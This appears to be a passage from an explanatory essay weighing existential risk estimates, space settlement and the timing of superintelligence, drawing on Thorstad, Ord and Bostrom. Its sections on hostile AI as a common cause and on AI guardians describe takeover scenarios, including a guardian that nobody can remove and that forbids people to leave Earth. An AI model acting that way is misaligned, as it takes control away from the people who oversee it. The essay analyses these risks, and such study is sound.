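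The simpler timing-only view assumes that people will inevitably build superhuman AI and that its danger is the same at every date. The first assumption is at least plausible, because a permanent worldwide ban seems hard to sustain. The second is much harder to defend, because safety research, competition and cheaper hardware can all change the danger. These factors don't all change it in the same direction, so rejecting the timing-only view doesn't show which date is safer. Suppose humanity faces other existential risks totalling 0.05% a year, which AI would end. Waiting 50 years would improve humanity's chances if it cut the transition risk from 10% to 7%, but would make them slightly worse if it cut that risk only to 8%.

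## Would surviving advanced AI make long-run human expansion likely?

If people build superhuman AI and survive it, settlements that can last without Earth may still be centuries away, and spreading to other stars could take thousands of years more. Humanity would have to survive every other danger in the meantime, and small risks compound. If the risk of existential catastrophe is r in every century, the chance of surviving n centuries is (1 − r)^n. At 20% per century, the chance of surviving ten centuries is 0.8^10, or about 11%.

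| Risk per century | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | 10,000 years | 10 million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | 1 in 5 billion | practically zero |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | practically zero |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | practically zero |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 1 in 22,000 |
| 0.0001% | over 99.99% | 99.99% | 90% |

Slow probes would take roughly ten million years to cross the galaxy. A long future therefore requires the risk to be very low already, or to fall.

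In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord put the total risk of existential catastrophe over the next century at one in six, and the risk from AI at one in ten. If the AI risk is independent of the others, the other risks total about 7.4%. If humanity survived AI but kept facing that 7.4% risk every century, it would have a 46% chance of lasting 1,000 years and about a 1 in 2,200 chance of lasting 10,000. Ord hopes for better odds because he thinks humanity can grow wiser and reduce the risk.

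Ord's estimates are also disputed. *Critical review of The Precipice* argues that engineered pandemics and unaligned AI are much less dangerous than he believes. If the true risk has been about 0.1% per century all along, humanity can reach other stars even if the risk never falls.

### What one safer century is worth

People who think existential risk is high often argue that reducing it has astronomical value, because so much of the future is at stake. David Thorstad (2023), a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, argues in *High risk, low reward* that these two beliefs are in tension, because a high risk in every century also makes a long future unlikely.

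The argument starts from a simple model by Ord. Every century that humanity survives has the same value, v, every century carries the same risk, r, and every catastrophe is an extinction. The expected value of the future is then:

V = v × [(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …] = v(1 − r)/r

The last step comes from writing S for the sum in brackets. Factoring out (1 − r) leaves 1 + S, so S = (1 − r)(1 + S), which gives S = (1 − r)/r. At a risk of 20%, the future is worth four centuries like this one, and at 0.1% it is worth 999.

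Now suppose a policy cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later risks alone. The chance of surviving the century rises by fr. Surviving it brings v for the century itself and v(1 − r)/r for all the later ones, which add up to v/r. The policy is therefore worth:

fr × v/r = fv

The level of risk cancels out, so a policy that cuts this century's risk by a tenth is worth 0.1v whether the risk falls from 20% to 18% or from 2% to 1.8%. In the first case, the policy is ten times as likely to prevent a catastrophe, but the expected future it saves is only a tenth as long. Even removing all of this century's risk is worth only v, the value of one extra century.

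Assuming that every century has equal value is unfair to anyone who expects humans to spread through space. A civilization expanding at a steady speed in all directions fills a volume that grows with the cube of time, so Thorstad also tries a model in which the value of each century grows at that rate. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 60.5v if the risk is 20% per century, and about 75 million v if it is 0.2%. Expansion therefore makes reducing risk much more valuable, but mostly for people who already think the risk is low. At 20% per century, expansion would also have to start soon, because humanity would have an 89% chance of dying out within the first thousand years.

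### If the danger is temporary

The *time of perils* hypothesis, which people often trace to the astronomer Carl Sagan, is that existential risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity gets through the present period. Someone who accepts it can still expect humanity to have a long future.

Let the dangerous period last N centuries, with a risk of r in each, and let the risk afterwards be a much lower r′. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is then worth:

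fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + fr(1 − r)^(N − 1) × v(1 − r′)/r′

The first part covers the dangerous centuries and is never more than fv. The second part can make up nearly all the value. It is the extra chance of surviving this century, times the chance of surviving the other dangerous centuries, times the value of the safe future.

Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.01% in each century after that. A policy that cuts this century's risk by a tenth raises the chance of surviving it from 80% to 82%. If humanity survives, the expected value of this century and all later ones is 10,000v, so the policy is worth 200v. That is 2,000 times the 0.1v it was worth when the risk stayed at 20% every century.

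| Centuries at 20% risk | Chance of surviving them | Value of the policy if later risk is 1% per century | If later risk is 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 2v | 200v |
| 2 | 64% | 1.6v | 160v |
| 10 | 11% | 0.4v | 26.9v |
| 20 | 1% | 0.1v | 3v |
| 50 | 0.001% | 0.1v | 0.1v |

So the dangerous period has to be short, and the risk has to fall very far after it. Thorstad compares two people who each have a 20% chance of dying every day. One faces this for a weekend and can then expect a long life, so it makes sense to spend heavily on surviving until Monday. The other faces it for a year, will almost certainly die whatever they do, and would do better to enjoy the time left.

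### How confident should anyone be in a fall?

Thorstad's 2022 working paper, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, uses the same model and calls the hypothesis "probably false". The published version finds three arguments for it inconclusive. But even a hypothesis that is probably false can account for most of the chance of a long future.

Matthew Rendall makes this reply in *Extinction risk and longtermism* (2024), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. He begins with the Stern Review, a British government report on climate economics, which assumed a 0.1% chance of extinction each year. At that rate, humanity has less than a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting 10,000 years. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks Stern's rate is at least ten times too high. At 0.01% a year, the chance of lasting that long is 37%. Someone who finds the two rates equally credible should average the two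 chances of survival, which gives about 18%. Averaging the rates first would give only 0.4%, because it ignores the possibility that the low rate is correct.

The same reasoning applies to the time of perils. Suppose someone thinks there is a 90% chance that the risk will stay at 20% per century forever, and a 10% chance that it will fall to 0.01% per century after this century. They should give humanity about an 8% chance of lasting 10,000 years, and almost all of that comes from the view they consider unlikely.

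Rendall's credence that something will secure humanity's long-run survival is 5% or 10%. When a commenter asked why it wasn't 0.5% or 50%, Rendall answered that it was a subjective judgment. In the example above, a credence of 0.5% would lower the chance of lasting 10,000 years from 8% to 0.4%. A skeptic can fairly say that even 0.5% needs support, because the hypothesis combines several strong claims: the risk is high now, will fall a thousandfold or more within a few centuries, and will then stay low for something like a million years.

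A commenter on the forum version of *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* thought these claims were less surprising than they look. Humans have existed for about 300,000 years, so the risk must have been low for most of that time. If it is high now, it could stay high or fall again, and neither seems strange in advance. The commenter asked whether someone who woke from frozen sleep in the 41st century should expect that world to be as dangerous as ours.

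Someone who woke up 20 centuries from now and found civilization still there probably shouldn't assume a 20% risk of catastrophe in the next century, partly because they would have evidence that people today lack. Humanity has about a 1% chance of surviving 20 centuries if each carries a 20% risk, and about an 80% chance if only the first does. Finding that civilization had survived would therefore favor the second view by about 70 to 1.

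### Wealth and safety spending

Anyone who believes in the time of perils needs to explain what will make later centuries safer. EA Forum's *Time of perils* quotes a list by the researcher Carl Shulman, who expects the risk to approach zero within a few centuries. The list includes cheap devices that detect and destroy pathogens, local production that recovers quickly from disruption, space settlement and aligned AI.

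Economic growth might also help humanity survive. Leopold Aschenbrenner published an early version of his model with Trammell alone in 2020. In it, some workers make consumer goods, which raises existential risk, and others produce safety, which lowers it. As people get richer, they gain less from each additional purchase and have more to lose by dying, so they should move more workers into safety. Under some conditions, the risk rises for a while and then falls toward zero fast enough to give humanity a real chance of lasting billions of years.

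Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for the hypothesis but has two main doubts. First, most people who fear AI and engineered pathogens think the danger comes from new technology, not consumption, and safety technology can itself be dangerous. For example, a system for pushing asteroids away from Earth could also push one toward it. Second, the model assumes that societies spend the right amount on safety, but in practice each country bears only part of the loss from a global catastrophe and would prefer that others pay to prevent it.

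### Settlement as insurance

Settling other worlds gives good protection against disasters that strike one world at a time. Suppose each settlement has a 20% chance of dying out in any century, independently of the rest, and the survivors later resettle the empty worlds. Humanity ends only if all n settlements die out in the same century, which has a probability of 0.2^n. If some common cause also has a probability c of killing everyone everywhere, the total risk per century is:

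c + (1 − c) × 0.2^n

| Settlements | Risk per century with no common cause | With a 1% common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20.8% |
| 2 | 4% | 5% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 1.03% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 1% |

If each century carries a 1% chance of a catastrophe that destroys every settlement at once, settlements beyond the fifth barely improve humanity's chance of lasting 10,000 years. That chance stays at about 37% however many more worlds are settled.

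Hostile AI is the most obvious common cause. Ord wrote that unaligned AI would probably affect every planet if it affected one, and concluded that settlement alone can't eliminate existential risk. By his estimates, little of the danger is local. He put all natural risks, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, at 1 in 10,000 over the next century, and climate change at 1 in 1,000. Thorstad points out that protection against these would barely help. By Ord's figures, removing both would lower the total risk only from 16.7% to 16.6%.

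Thorstad finds it hard to believe that a machine able to control all life on Earth would be "stymied by a few stubborn Martian colonists", or that people who had made a pathogen to kill everyone couldn't get it to Mars. Settlements around other stars would have years of warning, but humanity is probably millennia from building them. If the risk of existential catastrophe is 20% per century, humanity has only about a 1% chance of surviving the next 2,000 years.

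This objection is most persuasive before superhuman AI arrives. Once people have survived its arrival, the risk they all share depends on whether later AI systems can still turn hostile. If they can't, settlement could remove much of the remaining danger.

### Rendall's hermit colonies

Only a few settlements would have to survive for humanity to have a long future. Rendall (2024), in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, argues that some settlers would leave Earth for religious or moral reasons, or to protect humanity from extinction, and would deliberately cut off contact. A hostile AI that spreads as information needs someone to receive it. Some isolated colonies might also have their own superhuman AI to guard them, and others might give up modern technology altogether.

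A commenter replied that the AI wouldn't need a receiver, because sending an automated weapon is far easier than sending a human colony. Present-day spacecraft can reach Pluto in about ten years, and a colony there would be more fragile than a city on Earth. Rendall answered that an AI would need strange motives to hunt down hermits, and that defenders who could see an attack coming would have the advantage. The commenter thought the same question about motive applied on Earth, since an AI that wants every available resource has a reason to destroy a remote colony, and one that doesn't may have no reason to destroy isolated people on Earth either.

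The benefit of having many hermit colonies depends on why each might survive. If ten colonies each have an independent 10% chance of escaping a hostile AI, there is a 65% chance that at least one escapes. But if the 10% is the chance that the AI isn't interested in any of them, either all ten survive or none do, and the chance that at least one survives stays at 10%. I find the second case more plausible for colonies inside the solar system. Great distances make the first more plausible for colonies around other stars, although an AI that could launch replicators to other galaxies could presumably reach those colonies too.

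### Dangers that expansion creates

Expansion could also make humanity less safe. Daniel Deudney, who opposes space expansion in *Dark Skies* (2020), warns of war between settlements. Rendall's post quotes his comparison of the settled solar system to "the Polynesian diaspora—with hydrogen bombs". Deudney expects that weapons will at first take longer to reach their targets because the distances are greater, but will still be destructive enough to overwhelm the inhabited areas. Giant lasers might eventually strike across the inner solar system about as quickly as missiles now cross the Earth.

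Rendall replies that long journeys make war difficult and usually pointless, and that societies with little contact have little to fight about. Deudney himself accepts that distances in the outer solar system and beyond would rule out near-instant attacks. Distance is therefore a reason to worry much less about interstellar war, but settlements around other stars would come last. Humanity would first have to survive a period in which its settlements were close enough to attack one another and perhaps too dependent on Earth to survive without it.

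Another commenter on Rendall's post raised a problem that distance may not solve. Some technologies, such as a hostile superintelligence or self-replicating machines that consume every planet they reach, might let a single colony destroy all the others. If so, more colonies mean more places where somebody could build one. Suppose each colony has a 0.1% chance per century of building one. With 100 colonies, the risk to everyone is 9.5% per century, and with 1,000 it is 63%.

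Extra settlements make humanity safer if a catastrophe has to destroy each of them separately, but less safe if one settlement's mistake can destroy them all. Nobody knows whether any technology could cause that kind of destruction across interstellar distances. Rendall adds that his argument doesn't show humans ought to expand, since new dangers could outweigh the protection.

### AI as a guardian

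Aligned superhuman AI is the other main candidate for ending the time of perils, and unlike interstellar settlement it could arrive soon. If aligned systems came to do most of the world's work, including policing and defense, a newly built hostile AI would be vastly outnumbered and would find few unguarded resources to help it grow. Shulman suggests that the same systems could enforce treaties against weapons of mass destruction for billions of years. Rendall similarly suggests that a benign "singleton", a single AI with a permanent advantage over every competitor, might neutralize the other existential risks.

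Thorstad leaves this argument out of both papers, saying that it depends on too many difficult questions about AI to settle in an article. But in a podcast interview, Into AI Safety's *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, he argues against the singularity hypothesis, which often supports it. The hypothesis is roughly that AI will improve itself until it far surpasses human intelligence. If he is right, AI may never be powerful enough to suppress every other danger, but it would also be less likely to destroy humanity.

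Thorstad's more general challenge also applies to guardians. Pessimists think the risk is high because new technology has given people new ways to destroy themselves. Later technology will be even more powerful, so they need a reason to expect the risk to fall rather than rise. A guardian that improves along with other technology might be such a reason, but it would have to be extremely reliable. For humanity to have a 90% chance of lasting 10,000 years, the total risk must average no more than about 0.1% per century, including the risk that the guardian fails.

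The chance that AI makes later centuries safe can matter more than the chance of surviving its arrival. Suppose P(doom) is 10% and, if humanity survives, there is a 50% chance that AI lowers the total risk from all other causes to 0.01% per century. Otherwise, it stays at the 7.4% implied by Ord's estimates.

| Assumptions | Chance of lasting 10,000 years |
|---|---|
| P(doom) of 10%, 50% chance of a reliable guardian | 45% |
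| P(doom) of 5%, 50% chance of a reliable guardian | 47% |
| P(doom) of 10%, 75% chance of a reliable guardian | 67% |

Halving P(doom) adds two percentage points, while raising the chance of a reliable guardian from 50% to 75% adds 22. These inputs are only illustrative, and alignment research might improve both chances at once. But someone who gives a P(doom) of 10% and says nothing about later centuries has barely addressed whether humans will have time to reach other stars.

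### Safety that nobody can undo

Like an AI that blocks every rival, a guardian that nobody can remove could itself be an existential catastrophe, for example if it serves a dictator or enforces rules that people come to regret.

Making the guardian removable would reduce this danger but bring back some of the old one. If people have a 0.5% chance per century of switching it off and then destroying themselves, their chance of lasting 10,000 years is about 61%. A narrower guardian might be a reasonable compromise. Countries could jointly build and inspect systems that enforce a few bans, such as one on engineered pathogens, and leave everything else to human politics. They would still need ways to stop the systems' powers from growing and to correct mistaken bans.

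Expansion makes the problem harder because a colony ten light-years away could build a dangerous weapon a decade before anyone on Earth saw the evidence. The commenter who worried about colonies destroying one another saw two ways to manage this. Humanity could stay in its own solar system until it finds a form of government that works between stars, or it could send an independent AI to watch every colony and destroy any dangerous technology. The commenter feared that the AI option might turn into tyranny.

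A cautious guardian might therefore protect humans by keeping them at home. In the first row of the table, humanity has a 45% chance of lasting 10,000 years. If half of the reliable guardians could not be removed and forbade people to leave, humans would have about a 22% chance of both lasting that long and remaining free to settle other stars.

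## What do the estimates imply about hurrying or delaying advanced AI?

Two people who both put P(doom) at 10% can give opposite advice about when to build superintelligence if one counts only people alive today and the other counts everyone who might ever live. Nick Bostrom concluded in 2003 that safety matters far more than speed when future people are counted, and in 2026 that people alive today would often gain from moving quickly.

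### If all possible future lives count

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) starts from an apparent argument for haste. An advanced civilization could use the resources of the reachable universe to support a vast number of happy lives. Every year of delay wastes some of those resources, so the loss from waiting is enormous.

But extinction would waste all of them. Suppose the resources would last a billion years and support the same number of people throughout. If a delay of D years raises humanity's chance of survival from p to p + 0.01, it is worthwhile as long as:

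D / 1 billion < 0.01 / (p + 0.01)

Raising the chance from 90% to 91% is therefore worth waiting 11 million years. Bostrom likewise says one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years. He concludes that utilitarians, who judge actions by the total well-being they produce, should maximize the probability that people eventually colonize space rather than the speed of colonization.

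For realistic delays, the main downside of waiting is the risk from other dangers, and the lost resources hardly matter. The argument also requires that survivors can expect a very long future, which they can't if every later century is as dangerous as Thorstad's pessimists believe.

### If only people alive today count

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) takes a *person-affecting* perspective, which counts only the interests of existing people. Because about 170,000 people die every day, he compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition rather than to Russian roulette, the usual comparison.

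His simplest calculation compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. It needs two life expectancies:

- Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left. Life expectancy at birth is about 73 worldwide, and the median age is a little over 30.
- With a successful launch, medicine gives everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that constant rate, people live another 1,400 years on average.

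If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone immediately, it raises life expectancy when:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below 97.1%. The cut-off is so high because the potential reward is 35 times what people stand to lose. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the cut-off would be 33%. Bostrom considers 1,400 years conservative, since superintelligence might also prevent many accidents and infectious diseases.

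The 97% applies only to a choice between building superintelligence now and never building it. Even Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a ban with no time limit, seem to favor building it eventually, according to Bostrom.

### How long to wait

The more realistic choice is when to launch. Bostrom assumes that safety research reduces the risk by a constant fraction each year. By his formulas, waiting a little longer raises life expectancy if:

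rp > m₀(1 − p) − m₁

Here p is the current risk and r is the rate at which research reduces it. The yearly death rate is m₀ before a launch (1/40) and m₁ after a successful one (1/1,400). The left side is the risk that another year of research would remove. The right side is the chance of dying that year and missing a launch that would have succeeded, minus a small term for the value of that year of ordinary life.

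Rearranging the formula gives the risk below which people should launch at once, (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r). The table lists this threshold alongside some of Bostrom's optimal waiting times.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch at once if risk is below | Best wait at 5% risk | At 20% | At 50% | At 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | None | None | None | None |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
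| 10% | 19% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The "fall" is a fraction of the remaining risk, so a 10% fall takes a risk of 50% to 45%. Long waits make sense only when the risk is high and research reduces it slowly but steadily. If research is much slower than that, waiting is pointless, and if it is much faster, a short wait is enough.

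Bostrom then adds three assumptions. Many people care less about benefits in the distant future, so he discounts each year of life by 3% relative to the year before. Life after a successful launch might also be better, so he tries making it twice as good. Finally, he assumes that ten extra years mean more to someone who expects to live 30 than to someone who expects to live 1,390. The next table adds these assumptions one at a time. The waits are Bostrom's, and the cut-offs follow from his formulas.

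| Assumption added | Highest acceptable risk, if the choice is now or never | Best wait if a 50% risk falls by 10% a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 9.4 years |
| 3% yearly discount | 44% | 11.3 years |
| Life after launch is twice as good | 72% | 6.7 years |
| Extra years matter less in a long life | 61% | 8.4 years |

Discounting alone more than halves the 97% figure, because it reduces the value of living for centuries. But if life after launch would be much better, discounting can have the opposite effect, because impatient people would want that better life sooner.

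The best launch date also varies from person to person. If the risk falls by 10% a year, someone who expects to live another five years gains from an immediate launch at any risk below 65%. For someone who expects to live another 60 years, the threshold is 13%. Bostrom points out that giving extra weight to the worst-off, many of whom are old or sick, would therefore favor an earlier launch.

### The same 10%, opposite advice

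Suppose launching today carries a 10% risk of extinction, and research would reduce that risk by a tenth each year. Someone who counts only existing people should launch at once, because 10% is below the 19% threshold. Waiting another year would lower the risk by about one percentage point, but about 2.5% of people would die in that time.

Now suppose other dangers carry an existential risk of 0.05% a year, and superintelligence would end that risk. Someone who counts all possible future lives should delay superintelligence until another year of research would reduce the risk from AI by less than these dangers add. That happens after 29 years, when the risk from AI has fallen to about 0.5%.

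| | Launch now | Launch in 29 years |
|---|---|---|
| Average remaining life of people alive today | 1,260 years | About 700 years |
| Chance that humanity survives | 90% | 98% |

These two people agree on every fact. The first would accept a drop of eight percentage points in humanity's chance of survival, and perhaps in its chance of ever settling other stars, to save the half of today's population that would die during the wait.

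They might also need different versions of P(doom). Bostrom's 2026 calculation counts deaths, so it leaves out a takeover that leaves everyone alive. He suggests that the acceptable risk of misaligned superintelligence could be higher than the acceptable risk of extinction, because a misaligned AI might not kill everyone. Someone who wants humans to lead the expansion into space would have to include those takeovers in the risk.

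### Moving fast, then pausing

Bostrom doubts that safety research will progress at a constant rate. He expects a burst of progress once researchers can study the actual system and use it to help with their work. In one of his scenarios, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for the first four months or so after the system is ready, 25% for the next year and 5% for the following five years. The risk therefore falls by almost half in the first 16 months, then by less than a quarter of what is left over the next five years.

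With this schedule, the best pause is about 16 months whether the risk starts at 20% or 50%. If the system would normally take five years to build, but people could choose how fast to build it and the risk was 20%, they should get it ready immediately and then pause for 16 months. Bostrom's motto for this strategy is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He adds that a fixed pause is worse than launching early if safety tests go well and late if they don't.

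It makes sense to pause when a pause would help most, but hurrying until then could make the pause harder to achieve. Bostrom notes that the leading developer is only a few months ahead, and that a voluntary pause ends when a competitor catches up. So a 16-month pause would probably need an agreement between rivals who had just been racing each other. His model also assumes that building the system faster doesn't make it more dangerous, which is doubtful if developers save time by testing less.

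### Objections and Bostrom's answers

In 2016 the mathematician Olle Häggström worried that politicians might take literally Bostrom's claim that tiny reductions in existential risk are worth more than millions of lives. In *Full speed ahead!*, he says the same worry applies even more strongly to the calculations in Bostrom's 2026 paper.

One of his objections is that the model measures people's well-being and mostly ignores what they want. He suspects the average person wouldn't accept a 95%, 20% or even 1% risk of an AI apocalypse for a chance to live to 1,000. He also thinks developers should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before they launch superintelligence, and complains that Bostrom doesn't mention consent.

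Readers raised similar points in the comments on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and Bostrom answered some of them. Jan Kulveit objected that the surgery comparison leaves the patient's preferences out of the decision. Bostrom replied that a patient can make the final choice and still benefit from an analysis of the risks. This is a good defense of doing the calculation, but it doesn't answer the objection about consent, because whoever launches superintelligence risks everyone's life and not just their own, as a patient does.

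Kulveit also pointed out that people want their children to have happy lives and don't want the world to end. Bostrom answered that caring about children favors a later launch, but caring about elderly parents favors an earlier one. In his paper, he expects these effects to roughly cancel out. That may be true of living relatives, but it leaves out grandchildren who haven't been born. Bostrom said that concern about the world ending belongs in a separate analysis of existential risk, which he had set aside for possible future work.

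Another commenter thought that counting only existing people was too implausible a starting point to be useful, because it implies that earlier generations should have gambled humanity's whole future on any slim chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that governments spend much more on current citizens than on future ones. The commenter agreed, but said that caring less about future people is very different from not minding if humanity dies out.

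Even a modest concern for humanity's survival changes the result. In the earlier example, the risk starts at 10% and falls by a tenth each year. If people would give up a tenth of their expected lifespan to make humanity safer, they could halve the risk of extinction by waiting about six and a half years instead of launching at once.

Häggström also accuses Bostrom of setting up a *motte-and-bailey*, which means promoting a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged. Bostrom does say in the paper that it supports no particular policy on its own, and he told his critics that he considers the person-affecting view one part of a more complex ethics, worth studying separately, rather than the whole truth. But he also offers a motto as the paper's "practical upshot", which makes the paper easy to quote as a vague argument for acceleration. Kulveit predicted that people would quote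 it this way, and Bostrom conceded that this was plausible.

The case for hurrying also depends on whether people need superintelligence to live much longer. Bostrom accepts that an effective anti-aging therapy could justify a considerably longer wait. In his example, a treatment expected within five years cuts the rate of age-related decline by 90%. A 50-year delay would then harm people no more than a delay of less than ten years would at today's death rates.

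Under Bostrom's formula, if ordinary medicine gave people another 200 years instead of 40, the highest risk at which launching at once is best would fall from 19% to 4%, and someone who put the risk at 10% should wait about nine years. Bostrom thinks such a medical breakthrough is more plausible if superintelligence is still decades away. He doesn't estimate its probability, which is a serious gap because longer life is the main benefit in his calculation.

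### When a more precise P(doom) would help

As with the safety rules, a better estimate of the risk matters to the choice only if it could cross a threshold. For the choice of whether to launch now, in the example with 10% yearly progress, the threshold is 19% for someone who counts existing people and about 0.5% for someone who counts all future lives. Estimates of 3%, 5% and 10% all fall between the two. People with the same values would therefore agree about whether to launch now even if they disagreed about which of these estimates is right, although the higher estimates would justify a longer wait for those who count future lives.

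The superforecasters' median of 0.38% is below both thresholds, so someone who accepted it could launch superintelligence at once under either set of values. The comparison is only illustrative, because the superforecasters estimated the risk of extinction by 2100, not the risk from launching superintelligence today.

Mistakes very close to a threshold also do little harm, because the options are almost equally good there. At a 20% risk, the optimal delay is eight months, which adds less than a year to an expected lifespan of 1,120 years compared with launching at once. A more precise estimate is most valuable when credible estimates lie far from the threshold on both sides.

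The best length of delay often depends more on how fast safety progress reduces the risk than on how high the risk is at the start. If the initial risk is 50% and only existing people count, the best wait is zero when the risk falls by 1% a year, but more than nine years when it falls by 10% a year. Raising the initial risk to 80%, with the yearly fall kept at 10%, adds only about four and a half years.

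### Delaying superintelligence to 2040

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published a detailed scenario for delaying superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, a plan that requires a judgment of this kind. Axios reports that the group wants an international deal that includes the United States and China, with checks to verify compliance. Companies would disclose everything except their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained system, so that outsiders could look for safety problems.

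Whether a ten-year delay would be worth it depends on the risk before and after it. The table shows how low the risk in 2040 would have to be to justify the delay, under the same assumptions as before and without discounting.

| Risk of launching in 2030 | Maximum risk in 2040, counting existing people | Maximum risk in 2040, counting all future lives |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Never worth the delay | 9.5% |
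| 25% | 4.5% | 24.6% |
| 50% | 37% | 49.8% |
| 75% | 69% | 74.9% |

People who think the risk is very high can support a ten-year delay whether or not they count future lives, as long as the work done in that time would substantially reduce the risk. If the risk is 10%, the choice depends almost entirely on values. Someone who counts only existing people should reject the delay even if it would remove the risk completely, because more than a fifth of them would die during those ten years, while someone who counts future lives should accept it for a reduction of half a percentage point.

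The case for delaying advanced AI doesn't depend on superintelligence being certain, or even likely, to destroy humanity. According to Semafor, supporters of faster AI development have dismissed the idea that this outcome is inevitable, and they may be right.

The delay might also harm existing people less than the table implies, because AI would keep improving during it. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the average person becomes about 200 times richer during the 2030s. If progress short of superintelligence halved death rates over that decade, a delay that removed the whole risk would be worthwhile for existing people if the starting risk were above 11%, rather than about 21%.

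But a treaty could fail. Bostrom warns that countries might cheat through secret programs, that better hardware could make progress explosive once a pause ended, and that a temporary ban could become permanent or need oppressive enforcement. The risk in 2040 should therefore be a weighted average of the risk if the treaty holds and the risk if it collapses. Suppose the risk in 2030 would be 50%. If the treaty has an 80% chance of holding and reducing the risk to 20%, and a 20% chance of collapsing and raising it to 60%, the average is 28%. That is low enough to justify the delay in both columns, but a government would need evidence for the treaty's chance of holding and for the risk in each case, and none of these can be derived from P(doom).
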